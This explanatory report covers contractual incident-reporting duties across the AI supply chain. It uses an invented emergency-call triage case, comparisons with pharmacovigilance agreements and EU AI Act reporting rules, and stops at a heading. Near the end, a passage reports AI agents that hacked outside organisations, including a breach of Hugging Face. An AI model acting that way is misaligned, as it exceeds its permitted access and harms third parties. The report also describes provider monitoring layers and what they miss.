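# Contractual safety reporting duties between AI model providers and deployers

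## Who supplies, builds and uses an AI product, and what each can see when it fails

A contractual safety reporting duty is a term in a contract that obliges one party to tell another when a product they both helped build or deploy harms someone or nearly does. For products that run on artificial intelligence (AI), the parties are the company that makes the underlying model, the company that builds a product on it and the organisation that uses the product. Each holds different evidence when the product fails, and one party's evidence is rarely enough to explain what happened. Drug companies that share a medicine are in a similar position, and they sign contracts called safety data exchange agreements to divide the work of collecting, assessing and reporting harmful effects.

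### Roles in the supply chain

A model provider develops an AI model and supplies it to others, for example through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. Some customers buy access from a cloud reseller, a cloud company that offers other developers' models alongside its own services. An integrator builds a product on the model by writing its standing instructions (the prompt), adding data and other software, and designing the screen people see. The deployer is the organisation that uses the product under its own authority. End users operate the product and are often the deployer's staff. Affected persons are people whose lives the product's output affects, and they may never learn that the product exists. One organisation can fill several of these roles, as when a hospital builds an assistant for its own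 wards.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, describes much the same chain in different terms. Under its definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under their own name or trademark. The law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models* that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different actors, with obligations at both levels. A duty on the provider of an AI system, more clearly called the "system provider", will often fall on the integrator, while the company that trained the model has its own duties. The Act uses the narrower term "downstream provider" for a system provider that integrates a model, whether its own or one that another company supplies under contract.

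The label depends heavily on whose name is on the product. An emergency service that commissions an assistant and puts it into service under its own name becomes the system provider, even if it wrote none of the code. The cloud reseller is harder to place, because a "distributor" under the Act makes an AI *system* available on the Union market, and a company that only passes on access to a model seems to fall outside that definition. The 2026 amendment left the definitions of provider, deployer and distributor unchanged, according to *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Eduverse's copy of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The Act applies to affected persons in the Union, but its list of definitions does not include them.

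### An emergency call ranked too low

In an invented case, a regional emergency service in an EU country receives more calls at busy hours than its staff can answer at once. It licenses an assistant that listens to callers in the queue, estimates how urgent each emergency is and moves the most urgent up the list. A software company, the integrator, built the assistant on a general-purpose model and sells it under its own name. The integrator buys access to the model through a cloud reseller and has no direct dealings with the model's developer. One evening the assistant ranks a call too low. The call-taker reaches it late, the ambulance leaves late, and the caller dies.

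Such a product falls under the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes systems that "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons", as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024) by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA). A product can be high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a high-risk system that picks out life-threatening emergencies from a queue and alerts the call-taker, who then decides. The entry does not cover a tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords. The law firm Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), expected the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to apply from 2 December 2027.

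In December 2023 the Seattle Fire Department began running a product of this kind, made by the company Corti, on every medical call to 911. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department did not tell the public or put the software through the review that the city's surveillance ordinance provides for. A 2019 memo had warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that the department did not address the warning and that experts have called for it to suspend the software until a public evaluation is complete. City officials were also considering whether to track ambulance waiting times, according to FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026). Such records would matter in the invented case, because unless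 someone matches waiting times to the software's output, nobody can tell whether a low ranking made a patient wait longer.

Seattle is an early adopter of a demanding use of AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of US 911 centres use, pilot or evaluate AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

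### What each party can observe

The emergency service knows that someone died. It holds the recording of the call, the time the caller spent in the queue, the rank shown on the screen, the call-taker's actions and the ambulance log. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, makes the general point that deployers see a system in use, so their records can reveal faults the provider never thought to test for. But the service can see little of how the assistant arrived at the rank.

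The integrator can supply that middle part if it keeps product logs, which contain the transcript of the caller's words, the prompt, the model's answer and the step that turned the answer into a rank. The logs do not record the death, so the integrator may see the fatal call only as one of thousands of low scores. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* that automatic logs of hospital AI document each step of a system's execution but may lack clinical context and can be hard to interpret.

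The model provider can study the model's behaviour across many customers, within the limits of the data it is allowed to keep, and it knows when it changed the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI providers monitor in layers. Fast classifiers screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower ones re-examine the exchanges that the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews of pooled logs look for failures that the real-time screening missed. The fast screening looks for harmful or policy-violating content, so it would be unlikely to catch an urgency score that is well formed but wrong. If several integrators complain that the model has begun to play down the symptoms people describe, the provider may be the only company that receives all the complaints and can compare them.

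The reseller sits between those two companies and has records of which customer used which model version, when and how much. A developer that sells through a reseller may not know that the emergency service exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends looking to the companies that host models, not necessarily developers, for information on how many people use a model. Developers of open models, whose files anyone can download, may be poorly equipped to track this themselves. The report also cites a 2024 index of transparency at 14 major developers, which scored worst on downstream impact, with an average of 15%.

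Some of the earliest signs come from people with no contract. A call-taker may notice an odd ranking. The caller's family knows that help came late but may not know that software ranked the call. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such observations often lead to no action. Balendran and colleagues note that in healthcare, a physician who spots an AI error may have no effective way to report it.

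Several faults could have produced the same low ranking, and the records that would reveal each one lie in different places.

| Possible cause | Records that would show it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition misheard the caller | The call recording, set against the transcript | Emergency service and integrator |
| The prompt gave too little weight to a symptom | The prompt and the model's answer, set against the patient's outcome | Integrator and emergency service |
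| A model update changed how the model judges symptoms | Change history, and similar complaints from other customers | Model provider |
| The product ran on a different model version from the one the integrator had tested | Version and traffic records | Cloud reseller and integrator |
| The ranking was adequate, but staff missed an alert | Screen history and staffing records | Emergency service |

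To find the right row, investigators have to test the parts separately. Balendran and colleagues recommend first reproducing the error, then running ablation studies, which remove or replace one component at a time to see which one caused the error. For the emergency call, investigators would need the recording from the emergency service, the prompt and settings from the integrator, and access to the exact model version from the model provider or the reseller. If the model provider has retired that version, the test may no longer be possible.

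Judging how common the fault is also takes data from more than one party. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford University paper, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that reports of harm reveal little about the size of a risk without figures for how much people use the product. The emergency service can count its own deaths and delays, but only the integrator can count the calls its product ranked across all customers, so they need both numbers to work out a rate for the product as a whole.

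Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every potential indicator of harm. They list as an open problem how the parties should share responsibility for monitoring. The parties could settle this in a contract.

### Incidents, near misses and adverse events

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The death in the example is an incident if the low ranking contributed to it. If a call-taker had happened to pick up the call early and sent an ambulance in time, the low ranking would have been a near miss, and the emergency service might have been the only party to notice.

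Published definitions differ on whether an "incident" includes a near miss. According to a comparison by Sidhu and colleagues, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes "near harm" events, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events in which harm has occurred. Laws set narrower thresholds for what companies must report to authorities. If two companies sign a contract with a duty to report "incidents" but don't define the term, each could read it differently and cite a reputable source. Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. This would matter if, for example, a model update lowered rankings in five regions, since one fault might lead to one death and several hundred near misses.

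Bommasani and colleagues treat the difference between "adverse event" and "incident" reporting as a matter of vocabulary, since health agencies use the first term and transport and workplace safety bodies use the second for much the same purpose. Drug safety reporting also addresses causation. Balendran and colleagues explain that an adverse event report indicates only a potential link between the drug and the harm, and assessors later grade that link on a scale that includes "certain", "possible" and "unlikely".

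A workable duty to report AI incidents needs the same allowance for doubt, so suspicion has to be enough to trigger it. On the night of the death, nobody knows whether the ranking made a difference, because the caller might have died anyway. If the emergency service had to report only after proving that the assistant contributed, it would have to finish the investigation before telling the companies whose help it needs to carry it out.

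### Why companies that share a medicine need a contract

Drug safety monitoring, or pharmacovigilance, means detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the harmful effects of medicines in use. Trials before approval generally include no more than 3,000 people, Balendran and colleagues note, and leave out many patients with other illnesses, so rare harms tend to surface later, in reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. When two companies share a medicine, perhaps because one holds the licence and the other sells it in another country, a doctor's report can reach either of them. Health authorities hold companies to the reporting rules regardless of any agreement between them, but a company cannot report on time what its partner has not passed on. A safety data exchange agreement is meant to ensure that the company that receives the report passes it to the other before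 the deadline.

### Earlier proposals to borrow from drug safety

The idea of treating AI failures like drug reactions is several years old. Balendran and colleagues trace the word "algorithmovigilance" to a 2021 proposal by Embi for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. In AI policy, Guha and colleagues explored mandatory reporting of adverse events in 2023, and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, recommended adverse event reporting for AI. The California report of June 2025, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, built on the committee's recommendation, and some of the same people wrote both. Later that year, the Stanford paper by Gailmard and colleagues proposed a fuller design based on existing reporting systems in health, transport and digital security.

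Both 2025 works are mainly about reporting to government. Gailmard and colleagues define adverse event reporting systems as schemes "administered by or in conjunction with government entities". They favour mandatory reports from core AI model developers and voluntary reports from integrators and users, because they think developers have the most technical insight into how systems fail. The California report suggests a similar split.

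In the emergency call case, that split would require the model provider to report a death it might never hear of, while the emergency service and the integrator, which have the early evidence, could choose not to report it. Bommasani and colleagues want agencies to be able to pass anonymised findings to other companies, but an agency can pass on only what someone has reported to it. A contract could oblige the emergency service to tell the integrator, and the integrator to tell the model provider. The Stanford paper's design questions apply to such a contract almost unchanged: which events to report, with what information, by whom and by when, who may see the reports, and what penalties or protections apply.

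Searches of the web, preprint archives and the medical literature in December 2026 found no published work that applies safety data exchange agreements to AI. The closest is the article by Balendran and colleagues, which adapts five drug-safety practices: evaluation after approval, case reporting, data standards, causality assessment and spreading safety information. None of the five is a contract between companies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) also borrows from health, but for use by regulators and public monitors. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) draws on computer security and suggests that companies share incidents through a dedicated organisation.

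The closest contract templates come from AI law. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) points to model clauses for public buyers of AI, drafted with the European Commission's support. It also points to sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law, which help parties allocate responsibilities under the AI Act. Anyone who wants an AI agreement modelled on pharmaceutical agreements still has to draft it by analogy.

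## How drug companies divide safety reporting by contract

Drug companies that share a medicine usually sign their safety data exchange agreement, also called a pharmacovigilance agreement, alongside a separate commercial contract. Singer, Pileggi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pharmacovigilance Agreements* that the safety agreement sets each partner's role, the format of the data and the deadlines for exchanging it. The central party is the marketing authorisation holder ("licence holder"), the company licensed to sell the medicine.

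### When companies need an agreement

In the EU, binding regulations set drug companies' safety reporting duties, and guidance called good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) explains how to meet them. Experts from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the member states write the guidance in modules, according to EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*. Modules I and VI deal with contracts.

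Module I covers the licence holder's whole safety system. Romania's medicines agency, ANM (2013), published the text in English with the legal references adapted to Romanian law. This version requires a licence holder to have a contract when it enters a partnership that has a "direct or indirect impact on the pharmacovigilance system", or when it subcontracts part of the safety work, for example to a firm that answers doctors' questions about the drug.

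Module VI covers reports of individual cases. In the passage Singer and colleagues quote, a licence holder with a contractual partner should have "explicit procedures and detailed agreements" so that it can file valid reports on time. The procedures should cover how and by when the partners exchange safety information and which of them files with the authority, and should prevent them from filing the same case twice.

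The guidance is open to interpretation about what counts as a partnership. Medicines for Europe, the trade association for makers of off-patent drugs, takes a narrow view in *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement (“PVA”) required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2022). On its reading, a distributor that only stores and ships a medicine needs no safety agreement, but one that promotes the medicine or has its name on the package does. Two companies that market a new drug together under different brand names always need one.

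The dispute is about off-patent drugs. A company often sells another firm the right to use its registration dossier, the file of evidence behind a licence, and also supplies the tablets. The buyer then obtains its own licence. Some companies think they must exchange case reports with every such buyer, and a large company may have hundreds or even thousands of these arrangements. Medicines for Europe argues that no agreement to exchange reports is necessary, because each licence is independent. It warns that exchange on this scale creates duplicate reports, since each company edits a case under its own procedures and files its own version, which the authorities then have to merge with the others.

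The association's members would save work if regulators accepted this reading, and the paper states that it does not imply endorsement by EMA. The complaint about duplicates is consistent with Module VI. The argument that the products are separate is weaker, because the tablets may come from the same factory under the same dossier, and harm to patients in one country could matter to patients in another. The association answers that the authorities' own databases should be the shared record for old drugs, which would spare each company from building a worldwide record.

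In the US, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* requires the applicant, the US counterpart of the licence holder, to report any serious and unexpected event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 calendar days. "Unexpected" means that the drug's current labelling does not list the event. Any other company that the label names as manufacturer, packer or distributor has the same duty. To avoid duplicate reports, such a company may instead send its reports to the applicant within 5 calendar days, and the applicant is then responsible for reporting to the FDA.

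A distributor that chooses this option must pass on every serious event, including those the labelling already lists, so it doesn't have to decide whether an event is unexpected. It must keep a copy of each report, the dates it received and forwarded the report, and the applicant's name and address. The rule does not require a contract for any of this. Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission by the applicant or the distributor that the drug caused harm.

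### Work can move, responsibility cannot

A licence holder in the EU may delegate almost any part of its safety work, but under Module I the ultimate responsibility "always remains with the marketing authorisation holder". The guidance applies equally to the company that takes on the work, and authorities may inspect that company too. In the UK, penalties for safety-monitoring offences fall on the licence holder, according to a guide to agreements with service providers from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2018). MHRA inspectors assess the licence holder even if the failure began as a breach of contract, and the agency does not arbitrate between the parties.

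The rule also covers work that several licence holders share, such as educational materials that warn doctors or patients about a drug's risks. MHRA's *Responsibilities of MAHs participating in work sharing initiatives for additional risk minimisation* (2017) quotes the same passage of Module I and adds that the contract should provide for audits of third parties.

EU law makes an individual responsible for drug safety, as well as the company. Each licence holder must have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance, who lives and works in the European Economic Area, oversees the whole safety system and is the authorities' single contact point 24 hours a day. The qualified person may work for an outside firm and may serve several licence holders. Under Module I, the licence holder should tell this person early about a planned partnership and involve them in preparing the contract,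 so that the commercial team doesn't leave out the safety terms. The qualified person should also be able to trigger an audit and see information from contractual partners.

The qualified person and the inspectors rely on the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes how the licence holder's safety system works. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 520/2012* (2012) requires the file to include the qualified person's authority and contact details, the sites and databases that handle safety data, and a description of any subcontracted work. An annex lists the subcontracts by product and territory, along with all scheduled and completed audits. The licence holder must keep the file permanently and immediately available for inspection at a site in the EU. An inspector can therefore use the file to find out which outside companies handle reports about a medicine, and then ask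 for the contracts.

In its original form, the 2012 regulation required this list but did not prescribe what the subcontracts had to contain. Module I recommended detailed terms. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) made some of them binding from 12 February 2026. Each subcontract must now include:

- a clear description of the third party's role and responsibilities
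- the third party's obligation to exchange safety data with the licence holder, and the method of exchange, where relevant
- arrangements for audits and inspections
- the third party's consent to audits by or for the licence holder and to inspection by authorities

The same terms must appear in any further subcontract, and a subcontractor may not pass on a task without the licence holder's written consent. Under the regulation, licence holders must audit their subcontractors, and authorities may inspect those subcontractors, even if the contract does not yet provide for it. EMA announced in February 2026 that it would revise the GVP modules to match the regulation.

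These changes apply to subcontracted work. They may not apply to a partner that holds its own licence and files its own reports, because that partner is carrying out its own legal duty rather than a delegated task. The two companies still have to negotiate most of their terms.

### What a typical agreement contains

TransCelerate BioPharma, a consortium of 20 drug companies, publishes a model table of contents for safety agreements between companies that hold licences or run clinical trials. TransCelerate's *Pharmacovigilance Agreements Optimization Solutions* divides the table of contents into four modules: legal and administrative background, safety work, cooperation between the partners, and appendices. The model provides headings and points to consider, and the companies write the wording themselves.

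In a hypothetical case, a German company holds the licence for a heart drug, and a distributor in Portugal sells and promotes it. A cardiologist mentions to the distributor's sales representative that a patient on the drug has developed liver failure.

The scope clause lists the products and countries that the agreement covers, and should match the list in the master file. The definitions determine which events the distributor has to pass on. Under the US rule, for example, a death or a hospital admission is always serious. An event that leads to neither, such as an allergic tightening of the airways that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room, may still be serious "based upon appropriate medical judgment", so two companies could judge the same event differently. If the distributor has no medical staff, the partners can avoid such differences by having it forward every report, serious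 or not.

Next, the agreement must specify who receives reports and where they go. The sales representative is not a safety specialist, so the distributor must train its staff to recognise a report in ordinary conversation and send it to a named contact by an agreed deadline. The partners may also need a rule for cases that involve both companies' drugs. Medicines for Europe suggests one for companies that occasionally receive reports about each other's products. A company forwards a report that concerns only its partner's product, but if the report also concerns one of its own products, it files the report with the authority instead of forwarding it, so that the authority receives the case only once.

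One company usually holds the main record of cases, often called the global safety database. For a new drug, the developer normally holds it, according to Medicines for Europe. The licence holder must be able to maintain a complete database and open it to the authorities on request, even if a contractor runs it. In the example, the German company would record the liver failure in its database and ask the distributor to get missing details from the cardiologist.

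The agreement also names the company that assesses how serious each event was and whether the drug may have caused it. If both partners assess the same case, they may disagree, so the agreement needs a way to settle the question before the deadline. In its guide to service contracts, the MHRA recommends a dispute procedure for safety decisions. In the example, the German company would assess the case and file it with EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected adverse reactions.

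Other reports come from scientific journals. The US rule requires applicants to review published and unpublished scientific papers, along with reports from doctors and patients. If both partners search the same journals, they may each file the same case, so the agreement assigns the searches to one partner or divides them by country or language.

Periodic reports, which are regular summaries of a medicine's safety across many cases, also need data from both companies. In the US, the applicant files them quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annually. Each quarterly report is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter, so the partner has to send its figures well before then. US reports must also describe actions taken because of adverse events, such as labelling changes and new studies, which means the partner may have to supply more than case numbers.

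Reports can go missing between companies, for instance if an email fails or a case sits in the inbox of someone who has left. To catch this, the partners reconcile their records at regular intervals. One sends a list of the cases it forwarded, and the other checks the list against its database. The records a US distributor must keep under the 5-day option would support this check because they include the dates of receipt and forwarding.

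Reconciliation cannot reveal a report that the sales representative never passed on. An audit is more likely to find one, because an auditor can examine training records, question staff and read the original correspondence. Module I recommends regular audits based on risk. TransCelerate offers a scorecard for deciding which partners to audit first, and alternatives to the usual practice of partners auditing each other on a fixed cycle. EU law requires initial and continued training for everyone at the licence holder who does safety work, and the agreement should specify who trains the partner's staff.

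Some duties continue after the contract ends, because patients may still have the drug at home and doctors may report old cases to a distributor that no longer sells it. The licence holder also needs the records, since under Module I it must keep data about a medicine for as long as the licence exists and at least ten years afterwards. The MHRA advises companies to agree in advance on how to transfer records when a contract ends, and to consider keeping their own copies of records that exist nowhere else. Otherwise a company may have to rebuild its safety database from whatever it can recover.

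### Distributors, licensees and co-developers

The division of work depends mainly on which companies hold a licence. The table shows common arrangements, which the partners can vary.

| | Distributor without a licence | Licensee with its own authorisation | Co-developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the authorities | The licence holder | Each company, for its own authorisation | Each company, for the trials and licences in its name |
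| Direction of case reports | Distributor to licence holder | Licensee to originator, and back where local law requires it | Usually both ways |
| Main safety database | Licence holder | Usually the originator | The company the partners choose |
| Who files | Licence holder | Each company in its own territory | Divided by trial or country |

The distributor has the simplest role. It collects reports and forwards them to the licence holder, which does the rest. In the US, a distributor named on the label has its own reporting duty, which it can meet by forwarding reports to the licence holder.

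A licensee with its own authorisation must do more than forward case reports, because it answers to the authority that granted the authorisation. When two companies market a new drug under separate brands, Medicines for Europe says that the licensee always sends case reports to the originator, but the originator sends them to the licensee only if the rules in the licensee's territory require it. The originator therefore sees more of the worldwide evidence, and the licensee depends on the originator for warnings about harms elsewhere.

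Co-developers may share a drug before any authority has approved it, and each may run trials in different countries. A death in one company's trial could bear on the safety of patients in the other's, so each company needs to send reports to the other. Among the contracts covering trial data in the survey by Singer and colleagues, similar numbers had deadlines for each direction. Because both companies may still lack a licence to sell the drug, the agreement has to specify which of them keeps the main database.

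### Gaps in real agreements and attempts to standardise them

The MHRA's 2018 guide draws on inspections of licence holders that outsourced safety work. It reports that these companies "do not always include adequate text" in their agreements to manage that work and the risk of serious failures. Inspectors found agreements without enough detail, too few staff, poor records, weak oversight, qualified persons without enough authority, and master files with missing or wrong information. Sometimes the licence holder was at fault because it had not given the contractor what the contractor needed to do the job. The guide does not give figures for how common each problem was.

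It goes into most detail on moving data from one company's database to another's. Some companies had no plan for checking that the transferred records were complete and accurate by the time they needed them. As a result, they did not meet their obligations on case reports, periodic reports and the search for new risks. The agency advises companies to write contracts that set aside time and staff for a transition and guard against backlogs when a contractor takes on new work.

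A contractor may work for many licence holders, so one weakness in its work can affect several medicines. The MHRA now reminds contractors in its inspection reports to check whether a problem found for one client affects the others. It recommends that contracts require contractors to share relevant audit and inspection findings in anonymised form. The MHRA also warns against relying on standard templates for service contracts, because the services vary, though it accepts that templates may work well for safety data exchange between partners.

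Drug companies have tried to standardise those partner agreements. *Negotiating Your Way Through the Vigilance Agreement Maze* (Corbel-Ecalard, Kilgour-Christie et al., 2023) describes how TransCelerate developed its tools. No regulator had issued a template, so companies had written their own, and negotiations often returned to the same points. Companies were unsure which relationships needed an agreement, whether to put the safety terms in the main contract or an annex, and even whether a pharmacovigilance agreement was the same as a safety data exchange agreement.

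The working group first collected more than 300 terms that member companies used in their agreements. It grouped the synonyms, removed terms that only one company used or that an agreement did not need, and ended with definitions for 30. For the table of contents, it reviewed published inspection findings and invited comments from industry associations in the US, the EU and Japan. It also divided the life of an agreement into four phases: preparation, drafting and signature, implementation, and maintenance until termination. Corbel-Ecalard and colleagues found that difficulties continued after signature, when staff had to fit the promised steps into their existing procedures.

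There is some evidence that companies use these tools. In TransCelerate's *Improved Pharmacovigilance Agreement Process To Support Trial Start-Up*, an unnamed company reports that it used the glossary to create a new template for clinical trial supply agreements. This is a testimonial on the consortium's own website, and it doesn't show that the tools have made negotiations faster or reporting more reliable.

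### The missing licence holder in AI

All these arrangements depend on the licence. It identifies the company that must answer to the authorities, so the other parties know where to send their reports. The authorities can also penalise that company by revoking the licence. Under the US rule, the FDA may withdraw a drug's approval if the applicant fails to keep records and make the required reports.

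Most AI models have no licence or licence holder. In the emergency call case, the developer of the general-purpose model did not need a licence to offer it to customers, so the emergency service, the integrator and the reseller cannot use one to identify which company should collect reports about the model. The integrator has duties under the EU AI Act as the system provider, but it did not make the model.

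US drug law assigns safety reporting duties to the companies named on the label when a medicine has no approved application, as is the case for some legally sold medicines. For prescription drugs without an approved application, the rule in eCFR requires every company that the label names as manufacturer, packer or distributor to report serious and unexpected adverse events within 15 days. For non-prescription drugs without one, a retailer named on the label as distributor may make an agreement under which the manufacturer or packer submits the reports, according to Policy & Medicine. A contract can therefore move the reporting work to a company better placed to do it.

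An AI agreement could similarly name a lead party for incident reports, the company whose name is on the product. In the emergency call case, this would be the integrator, which would receive the emergency service's reports and pass suspected model faults up the supply chain. Because the integrator buys access through a reseller, the reseller's contract with the model provider would need a matching term. The lead party would owe these duties only to the other signatories, except where a statute already requires it to report.

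## What the law already requires AI companies and deployers to report

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three US states have since passed laws that cover developers of the most capable models. The EU and state laws give separate duties to the deployer, the system provider and the model provider, each with its own trigger and recipient. None of these laws makes a single company responsible for safety reports, as the licence holder is for a medicine. Several of the EU duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them.

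### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The Act's reporting duties mostly depend on the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system counts as serious if it causes any of these harms, directly or indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
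- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act does not define the word "incident" by itself. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. A company has to report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. In the emergency call case, the low ranking is the misclassification and the death is the harm. The call-taker's part in the delay would not rule out a report, because the draft covers indirect causes, such as an AI error that misleads a doctor.

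This definition excludes near misses, so if the patient had not been harmed, the low ranking alone would not have required a serious incident report.

The draft interprets some of the harms broadly and others narrowly. A hospital stay or a temporary loss of a body function can be serious harm to health, so a late ambulance may have to be reported even if the patient survives. The draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to breaches that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. Article 3(49) contains no such limit, and a court could read it more broadly. This would matter if the assistant ranked callers with a foreign accent lower than others. The integrator might have to report the pattern even if nobody died.

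### What deployers and system providers must report

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, it must report in the provider's place. The draft treats a provider as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours, so if nobody checks the integrator's inbox, the emergency service could have to prepare the full report itself.

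The same article also applies when no harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to think that the system, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the system. This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to report near misses. One odd ranking might not be enough to trigger the duty, but a series of them could be.

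Article 73 requires the system provider to report to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days, counted from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. After a death, the limit is 10 days, and suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider that lacks the full facts may file an incomplete report and complete it later.

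The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. If a product is built on another company's model, this restriction binds the integrator as system provider, but the model provider might update or retire the model without knowing about the investigation. An integrator that needs the old version preserved has to secure that by contract.

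Since the 2026 amendment, a company that develops both the model and the high-risk system, or whose corporate group does, generally reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, instead of a national authority. The AI Office then passes the information to the authority in the provider's home country. In the emergency call case, the integrator would report to the national authority because it is unrelated to the model provider. If the model's developer sold its own emergency assistant, it would report to the AI Office.

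Other laws can take the place of Article 73. If the assistant counted as a medical device, the AI Act would require the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the medical device rules would govern a report of the death. A similar limit applies to certain high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft guidance places many systems in energy, water and banking in this group. An agreement that covers several products may therefore need a different reporting route for each.

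Article 72 requires system providers to look for problems as well as respond to reports, by actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. Deployers may supply this data, and Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the system and inform the provider where relevant. The Act does not specify the data, format or frequency. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans, but the amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, which the European Union said would give providers more flexibility. In the same year as the amendment, by contrast, the Commission made specific terms mandatory in subcontracts under drug safety rules.

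### What model providers must report

The Act places a separate reporting duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. Under Article 55(1)(c), as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it, these providers must track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". Providers of other general-purpose models have no such duty.

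The Act doesn't set a number of days for these reports, and its definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems, not models. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the missing detail. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter contains four measures, which cover finding incidents, the content of reports, deadlines and record-keeping.

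To find incidents, signatories review sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They also undertake to make it easier for downstream companies, users and other third parties to report what they know, either to the signatory or directly to the AI Office and national authorities. Where direct channels exist, signatories undertake to tell third parties about them. The Code does not prescribe a form or response time for the signatory's own channel.

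A report should cover the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It should also set out the provider's response, any recommendations to the authorities, a root cause analysis, and any related pattern from the provider's monitoring, which can include data on near misses. For the emergency call, the model provider would have to get much of this from the integrator and the emergency service.

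The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations

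The period starts on the day the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory then updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Signatories keep the documentation for at least five years.

The Code binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to do so in 2025. Article 55 still applies to non-signatories, which have to show by other means that they comply. The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by a formal legal act. The amendment's recitals describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", though providers may still rely on a code the Commission has assessed as adequate.

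The Commission also publishes a reporting template for these models, which RSM, an accounting and consulting network, dates to 4 November 2025. According to act legal, the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. US drug regulations include a similar assurance for companies. The template is separate from the draft form for high-risk systems that the Commission released with its September guidance.

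The first enforcement cases involve incidents that began inside AI companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) that one of these incidents, OpenAI's breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, was reportable under the Act. In such cases, unlike the emergency call case, the developer ran the tests and holds most of the records.

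### Which EU duties apply today

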